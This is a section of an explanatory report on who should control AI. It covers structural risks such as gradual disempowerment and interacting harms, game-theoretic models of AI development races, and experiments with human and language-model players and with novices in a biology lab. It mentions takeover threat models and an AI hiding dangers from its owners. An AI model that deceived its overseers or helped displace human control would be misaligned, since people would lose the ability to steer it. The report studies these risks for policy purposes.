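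A free market of AI developers doesn't prevent any of this. Companies that insist on human decisions risk losing to companies that don't, and competition among developers makes AI cheaper, so it replaces people sooner.

A monopoly on AI would end competition among developers but not among their customers. If one company sold all the world's AI, thousands of law firms, retailers and factories would still compete to replace their staff with it, and so would armies. The monopolist could refuse to sell AI for some purposes, but it would not need ordinary people any more than its customers would.

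Even an AI monopolist might not stay in control. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out to Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The aristocrats are an imperfect comparison because an AI monopolist would own the new source of wealth, but the kings are a better one if the monopolist lets AI run things.

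How quickly people would lose influence depends on how much keeping them involved slows a company's growth. Suppose all companies earn the same return, but those that support people reinvest 95% of their income while the others reinvest 99%. By the time the others have grown ten-thousandfold, the companies that support people have grown nearly seven-thousandfold, so they are still important. If waiting for human approval halves a company's growth rate, however, it grows only a hundredfold in the same time and ends up at 1% of its competitors' size. Supporting people may therefore slow growth much less than waiting for their decisions, so people could stay rich long after they stopped making them.

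*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption would give institutions time to adapt. But if it came after AI could already do most jobs more cheaply than people, companies could keep replacing workers with existing systems.

The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest concern how people use AI more than who develops it. They include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least say. The measures would therefore have to be international. The governments enforcing them would also have to remain answerable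 to their citizens, and it is uncertain whether they would.

Another proposal is to give people AI delegates that represent their interests. Open weights would help, since nobody could secretly change the loyalties of a delegate running on its owner's machine. Open weights would also make AI harder to tax or restrict. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is convinced of the danger, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that every option he knows of seems horrible.

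### Harms that make each other worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) looks for a route to catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor an AI with limitless ambitions. He assumes that at first no single actor dominates the world and that events move slowly enough for people to follow. In his model, AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These harms interact and together do much more damage than they would separately, enough to destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

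Harms interact mostly when one weakens society's ability to respond to others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the government. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals. Rich people may be too well protected to notice what is happening to everyone else, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

Suppose officials can respond fully to two emergencies a year, and each emergency costs $1 billion with a full response and $5 billion without one. Five equally severe emergencies cost $5 billion if one happens each year, but $17 billion if they all happen in the same year, because three of them don't get a full response.

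Bales thinks this could end in extreme concentration of power, in a society run by AI systems that nobody steers, or in a takeover that a healthier society would have resisted. He argues only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so he leaves out much of the good an early disaster might do by prompting regulation. Scott Alexander relies on that effect in the case of misuse.

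This threat model doesn't clearly favor open or closed AI models, because it includes both the spread of dangerous weapons, which closed models might limit, and the concentration of power, which they might worsen. Bales would give priority to preventing concentrated power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate, and he favors pluralistic decision-making. These priorities suggest having several developers and divided oversight. Limits on how many emergencies institutions can handle also favor slower deployment and some spare capacity in hospitals, courts and regulators, whoever develops the AI.

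Many people can also be harmed at once because they depend on the same system. Woods (2025), in slides for a Norwegian seminar, gives the example of the Amazon cloud service failure on October 20, 2025, which cut off critical services for many apparently unrelated organizations. Hospitals, banks and power companies that all relied on one AI model would be exposed in the same way, even if the model didn't misbehave.

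A shared flaw in AI can be harder to notice than an outage. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that several AI agents may check a piece of work and confidently agree because they share a weakness. A person supervising them would take their agreement as a sign that the checks had worked.

This danger favors variety among models, which a large number of developers doesn't guarantee. Ten companies that adapt the same open-weight model may offer less variety than three that train their own, although open weights do let a hospital keep a backup running when its usual provider fails. Regulators can also reduce variety if they make every developer use the same safety technique, because a flaw in it then affects them all. They could avoid some of this by setting a standard and letting developers decide how to meet it.

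| Version of structural risk | Openness | Frontier developers | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Enough disclosure for rivals to check each other | One, or many under a common rule | A rule that binds every competitor |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unclear | No number is enough | International limits on use, enforced by accountable governments |
| Interacting harms | Unclear | Probably several | Divided, with spare capacity |
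| Shared dependence | Open weights useful as backups | Several with different systems | Standards that allow different methods |

The versions are closest to agreement in the oversight column, where all except interacting harms support some collective limit or standard. The term "structural risk" is too broad to support any conclusion about openness or the number of developers.

### Is structural risk a separate threat?

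A skeptic could argue that structural risk reduces to other threat models once we identify the actors responsible. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade with each other ever faster until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The skeptic would ask why an AI system that served its company's shareholders would let them suffocate. If the system hid the danger from them, it was misaligned, and if they knew and carried on at everyone else's expense, the problem was misuse or concentrated power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also makes the distinction less clear, because it treats human disempowerment as similar to what it calls loss of control.

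On the structural argument, an honest warning may not be enough, because a company whose board learns it is helping to ruin the world will still lose its customers if it alone slows down. Critch tells several versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate to keep up. All of them end the same way because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who does what. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, would explain such outcomes by the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulations and unions, rather than by the choices of particular firms.

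Skeptics can answer that a few governments have power over most of the AI industry. If their own AI systems credibly warned them of extinction, these governments would have strong reason to prevent it, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying each other. This is a good reason to think the most extreme scenarios are unlikely, at least if alignment works. It is less convincing about slow losses of influence, which may never produce a moment of obvious danger. To act on the warning, the governments would also need to agree on limits for everyone, which many people who fear structural risk already recommend.

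Structural risk is probably best understood as a kind of cause that can lead to the same catastrophes as the other threats. Two of Bales's three endings, a takeover and extreme concentration of power, also appear in other threat models. The separate category is still useful for deciding who should control AI, because replacing a reckless developer with a careful one may do little good if the careful one soon faces the same choice. Critch considers it arguably necessary both to give AI systems strong preferences against marginalizing people and to reduce the competitive pressure on whoever uses those systems.

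## Mathematical models of AI races

Critch's proposal to reduce competitive pressure depends on the assumption that the pressure changes what developers do. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have explored that assumption by modeling AI races as games, in which each developer does whatever is best for itself given what the others do. These games can show what someone must assume about prizes, disasters and rivals to conclude that fewer developers, more secrecy or a common rule would make a misalignment disaster less likely, though the games can't show how real companies behave.

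### Winning by cutting safety

In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented in *Racing to the Precipice*, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety costs speed, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

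- 1 for a team that builds a working AI
- 1 − e for every other team when that happens
- 0 for everyone after a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower then gets about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to cut its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe and still win. If there is no lead,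 disaster is certain.

This model gives the simplest form of the argument for a secure lead. None of the competitors is reckless, but the leader takes fewer precautions than it would if the follower were further behind.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1, where µ is the maximum capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity then halves safety, unless teams were already choosing complete safety (s = 1). When µ is high, teams have less to gain from reducing safety, because their capabilities usually differ so much that doing so rarely changes who wins.

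This table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5. The percentages are chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win when there are many teams.

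Enmity between teams has the most consistent effect on the risk of disaster. With five teams, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5 and zero at 0.2. If a merger of companies made China's government more hostile, the added enmity would offset some of the benefit of having fewer teams.

The paper is best known for the claim in its abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Its formulas only partly support this. The danger is never greater when teams know no capabilities, including their own, than it is in the alternatives. But knowing everyone's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own when µ and enmity are low, as in the left half of the table.

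*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that even the part of the original result that holds depends on an extreme assumption. In the original model, the team with even the smallest advantage is certain to win, so teams that discover they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners. The paper adds luck to the model and finds that teams compete harder when they learn they are close and relax when they learn they are far apart. The first effect is larger when small leads decide the race, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, but public knowledge is often safer when luck plays a moderate role.

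They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This seems more realistic, since a company in third place can also lose control of a model. The race becomes riskier as more of the danger comes from the losers' systems, because weak teams take the fewest precautions and every team relies on the others to be careful.

### Winning by going faster

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which developers get ahead by spending more on capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. The race covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

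Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research (always 5%) and capability research. Cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because computing power doubles every six months.

The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the developer's best model, h(F) is the danger of having that model in use, k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties, and S is the safety knowledge accumulated so far. Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower gives developers more safety knowledge when they reach each level, but exposes them to danger for more months. Gan adds up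 the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a 75% chance.

Developers also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, up from one in three with no lead. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's value.

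With three developers, each adds only its own third of the industry's hazard when it speeds up. It counts that third against the entire benefit of arriving sooner, which includes a better chance at the prize. If all three speed up together, the hazard rises three times as much and nobody's chance at the prize improves. Gan expresses the difference as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that would justify waiting one more month:

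- Under a common rule, the hurdle is r.
- For a racing developer, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the discount rate (0.25% a month), N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start helps (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three developers, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

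| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, with a common rule limited to a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, if speed didn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
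| Three, with an unlimited common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule that brings the risk down to 6% nearly halts capability research, leaving it less than a thousandth of the computing power. That rule maximizes only the developers' joint payoff, so one that also counted everyone else's losses might slow research even more. A rule that governments would tolerate for only a year does little better than merging three developers into two.

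### What goes into the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members regard them as judgments. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ so that they would choose that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that developers race this fast. It shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and how much a common rule would help if the rest of the scenario were right.

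If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, the contest is no longer needed to explain the race, because developers that discount the future and ignore two thirds of the hazard would spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed won them nothing. The fitted model also breaks down if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, though developers still race if κ keeps its original value.

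In Gan's calculation, the gap in danger between racing and a common rule has two causes. Developers compete for a prize, and each ignores most of the hazard it adds. The share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if developers must first count all the hazard they add, the contest explains only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65% in the main scenario and 44% in the one that starts from 25%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a developer that ignores most of the hazard will take bigger risks for the same prize.

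The most important assumption is probably that safety research works. If developers learned nothing from it, waiting would only expose everyone to danger for longer, and a common rule wouldn't slow anybody down. Someone who expects alignment to take decades could accept all of Gan's reasoning about incentives and still doubt that 69 months would be enough.

Forcing racing developers to devote more computing power to safety reduces risk less than slowing all of them. If every developer has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing developers raise research to the remaining 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk is about 4%. Gan therefore expects that the safety audits in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race.

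### One careful developer

In Gan's model, one developer can make the race safer by slowing down alone, but it reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a slightly larger share of the reduction from an equally mild rule, but still less than a third. For example, one developer that limits its research to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, while a rule holding all three to 10% lowers it to 52%.

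When one developer slows down, its rivals may speed up. If a developer slows slightly in an even race between N developers, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a developer has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio Gan uses. With four it is 8, so the same prize would give the rivals a reason to speed up. A company that slows down to set an example may therefore not know enough about the market to predict whether its rivals will follow.

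Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's public policy school explains that rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to a safer pace (UChicago Harris, 2026). Such a commitment is hard to make credible if the company can secretly abandon it.

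In their model, as in Gan's, having more firms is dangerous, but for a somewhat different reason. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool toward speed. In his comparison, Gan assumes that each added developer brings its own computing power and that the industry's hazard at any common pace stays the same. Gan also tries a version in which each new developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. Each developer may then do less research as the number of developers grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases calculated, from one developer to five.

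Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources speeds up AGI but makes it less likely to end in disaster, because firms can also put more into safety. Restricting computing power, which people who fear misalignment often support, could therefore increase the risk when there are few developers.

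In the same model, a public project can help, but only if the government really does put safety ahead of speed. The project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would operate alongside those firms rather than merge them all into one.

### Secrecy in one model, publication in another

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, all developers work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, so research no longer improves anyone's chance at the prize.

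Publication also makes each developer count the full hazard. With three developers, research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same research by all three would. That developer gets a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and adds a third of the hazard. Because both shrink by the same proportion, the developer faces the same trade-off as under a common rule, and together the developers slow to the 69-month pace without anyone ordering them to.

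Research that everyone can copy immediately isn't worth rushing. Dean Ball objected that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, and much the same effect makes the developers in Gan's model safer.

Real publication falls short of this ideal in several ways. A developer that publishes after a six-month delay has a head start of that length, which multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Developers can keep some research private, and they have more reason to do so when everyone else publishes. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what American developers publish. The result does not apply directly to open weights, because a developer can release a finished model without revealing how it trained the model or what it has learned since.

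Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, but they analyze a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, which doesn't make any team more capable. In Gan's model, developers share their findings. A company can disclose either kind of information without the other. For example, it can announce that its internal model is six months ahead without publishing the training methods that would help rivals catch up.

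The two models still disagree when both consider the same act, publication. If publication makes all the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model equally capable, and the teams know it, the lead Δ is zero. The winner's safety, Δ/e, is then also zero, and disaster is certain. In Gan's model, equally capable developers slow down almost to a halt.

A developer can still get ahead after publishing in Armstrong and colleagues' model, by skipping precautions, but not in Gan's, because safety effort there is fixed and rivals immediately share every gain in capability. A real company that had published all its methods could still test a new model for two weeks instead of three months and reach customers first. Publication might therefore slow research without affecting the race to release, unless a common rule also required the tests. Someone who fears misalignment could reasonably favor secrecy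 or publication, depending on which of these races seems more dangerous.

### When firms hold back by themselves

Information has another effect if developers can respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. At any time, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of safety, and would end both firms' profits forever.

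A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which level firms advance no faster than safety once they have reached it. Which one self-interested firms can sustain depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is:

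- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to pace forever would last.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but racing at all times can't.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up if both pace. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races, which is larger because the firm also falls behind its rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous. It is also easier when safety progresses faster, because firms then give up less by keeping to the speed of safety progress.

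In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. A government could then do a lot of good just by changing both firms' expectations at the same time.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a new model stays secret for six months. A firm that starts racing secretly gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and it can keep that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard is high enough for pacing but never reaches the upper cutoff, firms keep pacing only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow companies' internal research.

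Knowing how capable one's rivals are can prevent a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can make a race worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to race if a rival does, and the threat works only if they would notice the rival racing. Their assumption that firms can respond to each other fits a race that lasts for years better than a single choice does, but a sudden jump in AI research speed could leave too little time to react.

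Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion with two players. Tan's model, first released in December 2025, considers the moment when a player could deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the loser gets a share S of its value, and otherwise both players suffer a loss D. (Tan's π is unrelated to Gan's.) The payoffs are:

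- for the player that deploys, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that doesn't, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the loss from disaster. Suppose deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 50%, the loss from disaster is 10 and the loser gets nothing. A player will then deploy any AGI worth more than 2, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 12. If the loss from disaster is 100, the threshold for deploying is still 2, but the break-even value rises to 102. Tan calls the range between the threshold and the break-even value the "suicide region".

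A player that considers itself more careful than its rival is even more eager to go first. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, and disaster carries a loss of 10. It would then rather deploy its own AGI than let the rival deploy, even if its own were worth nothing. This motive grows stronger the more the player fears disaster, so a sincere fear of misalignment can make a race worse.

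Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether the size of the danger restrains anyone, mainly because their models give the players different options. Tan compares deploying first with watching a rival deploy, so somebody is always about to deploy, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let both firms wait. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first, but replies that it describes the situation before a race begins. That reply is fair if neither side can see the other pause, but with good inspections, waiting together may remain possible until very late.

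Who suffers from an accident also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who tend to copy successful strategies, with disasters that wipe out only the gains of those who took risks. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast in a short race, developers settle on safe methods without regulation once the chance of disaster exceeds about 78%. Regulation is needed to make them safer when the chance is between about 33% and 78%. The danger deters them because they bear the loss themselves, which is also why Tan wants private liability for unsafe deployment. A company can't pay damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability for lesser disasters would discourage the same careless deployments.

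Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that unsafe development is less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. Regulators might then affect the whole industry by focusing on a few influential companies, without reducing the number of developers.

### Making the prize smaller

All these races depend on a reward for getting ahead, and AI may not offer a large one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find they often do better. The race may also have no end, with companies trying to stay ahead year after year. With three separate, secretive developers, the risk in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 12% if being first brought no reward.

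Competition can even improve safety when customers suffer from failures and can see them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to a language model and lose money when it gives customers bad advice. Competition generally makes these businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, though the company that supplies the model may invest too little. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The result suggests that a developer's record on chatbot errors is a poor guide to its behavior in a race where the danger falls on everyone and customers notice it too late.

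Developers could agree to share a large prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model: the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose it gives away half, and the other firms regard such a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. This reduces an enmity of 0.8 to an effective 0.5. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then raise its safety from 0.375 to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster from about 63% to 40%.

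In Tan's example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the AGI's value to eliminate the suicide region. This much sharing would make the race safer without changing the number of developers or publishing anything. But someone would have to force the winner to share when it already controlled the most powerful technology in the world. Bova and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that firms have strong reasons to find ways to make their promises to share credible.

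### What the models recommend

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Number of developers | Openness | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Skipping precautions can win the race | Usually fewer | Hide capabilities | Agreements that reduce enmity |
| Emery and colleagues | Luck also affects who wins | Always two | Often better to reveal capabilities | Not modeled |
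| Gan | Speed helps win a prize, and each developer ignores most of the hazard | Fewer, if no common rule binds them | Publish all findings at once | A common rule on speed |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety compete for the same resources | Fewer | Not modeled | Binding commitments, perhaps a cautious public project |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can see and answer each other's moves | Always two | Reveal internal capabilities | Outside evaluators |
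| Tan | Somebody is about to deploy, and ruin is shared | Always two | Not modeled | Liability and a shared prize |

Most of the models that vary the number of developers favor having fewer, as the usual mapping predicts for misalignment. The results in the openness column are much more mixed. None of the models includes terrorists, who could also read whatever developers published, so the case for publication is weaker than it looks if misuse is also a concern.

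A bigger omission is the possibility that the winner abuses its power. In every model, a race that ends without a disaster ends well, at least for the winner. Armstrong and colleagues could represent fear of a rival's dictatorship as high enmity, but that fear would only make teams cut more corners, and the dictatorship itself would not count as a catastrophe.

The omission matters most for the choice between a single developer and a common rule. When N = 1, Gan's racing hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule, so both arrangements carry a 6% risk. Suppose that, if this risk is avoided, a single developer has a 20% chance of seizing power, while the chance that one of three developers under a common rule does so is 5%. The total risk is then about 25% with a single developer and 11% under the common rule.

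A single developer would still be far safer than three racing developers, whose total risk is 76% if they also have a 5% chance of a power grab. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, however, the chance of catastrophe is 25% with racing and 3.8% with a single developer. The single developer then becomes the worse choice once its chance of seizing power exceeds about 26%. People who accept all the equations can still disagree about a merger, because none of the equations includes the chance that the winner can be trusted.

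## Controlled experiments

Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind these arguments in small experiments. They can have volunteers race each other for small prizes, have novices try laboratory work with and without AI, and give models from different companies the same test. Each experiment tests one step in a longer argument about who should control AI.

### People in a race

Mathematical models of AI races assume that developers respond to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom finished. Each person played a company racing against one other player. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race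 lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all their points from the race. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose safe. But a player who chose unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, could expect about 99.

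Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference, and had also predicted that people who like gambling would take more risks in the race, but neither prediction held. The group with a 10% maximum risk chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. Comparing this group with the other two gives weaker evidence because the researchers added it later and recruited it from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of it, but only 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk.

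The rival's last move mattered more, according to analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that barely reached statistical significance. In a simpler analysis that did not let the effect of position vary with recent moves, players who were behind were no more likely to choose unsafe. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of temperament, since players who take risks tend to get ahead.

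The stronger result supports Fudenberg and Koh's view that competitors watch and respond to each other, which would make visible restraint more valuable than secret restraint. It gives less support to the idea that danger itself deters developers. The players bore the risk themselves, yet more than half of their choices were unsafe when the maximum risk was 90%. Much of the loss in a real catastrophe would fall on other people, so the danger should deter developers even less. But people may be more careful when they are risking their lives rather than £2.

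The experiment can't show whether fewer developers would be safer, because every race had two players. It also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because no group played without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same game and extended it to as many as five companies. In the two-player version, the seven models behaved very differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players varied a great deal, but most of the models individually kept to a narrow range of behavior.

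Only two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played races with three to five companies, in 180 races total. The payoffs in this table follow from the rules of the game.

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Points per round if all choose safe | Points per round if all choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Four | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 |
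| Five | 22% | 84% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Risk-taking didn't rise steadily with the number of companies for either model. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. With five companies, for example, each company loses money in a round where everyone is careful. The experiment therefore neither supports nor undermines most mathematical models' prediction that more developers means more risk.

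It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The models that played may have done better, but their behavior depended heavily on how the instructions described them. Describing a company's boss as a bold risk-taker rather than very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI systems decide how much testing to do, the wording of the systems' instructions could matter more than the number of rivals.

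### Novices in a biology laboratory

The misuse argument assumes that a model can help amateurs do dangerous work they couldn't do otherwise. By early 2025 there was some evidence for this. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether that knowledge would help novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual filters for dangerous requests. The rest had only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a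 virus from its genetic sequence but used a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nearly everyone failed, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its result isn't strong evidence that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, who expected 27% with AI and 12% without.

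The partial results suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Combining the results, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tenfold effect on single tasks for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

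Those models are now more than a year old, so it matters why they helped so little. Newer models might not help novices much if the novices failed for lack of hands-on practice, but could help a lot if they failed because the older models' advice was bad.

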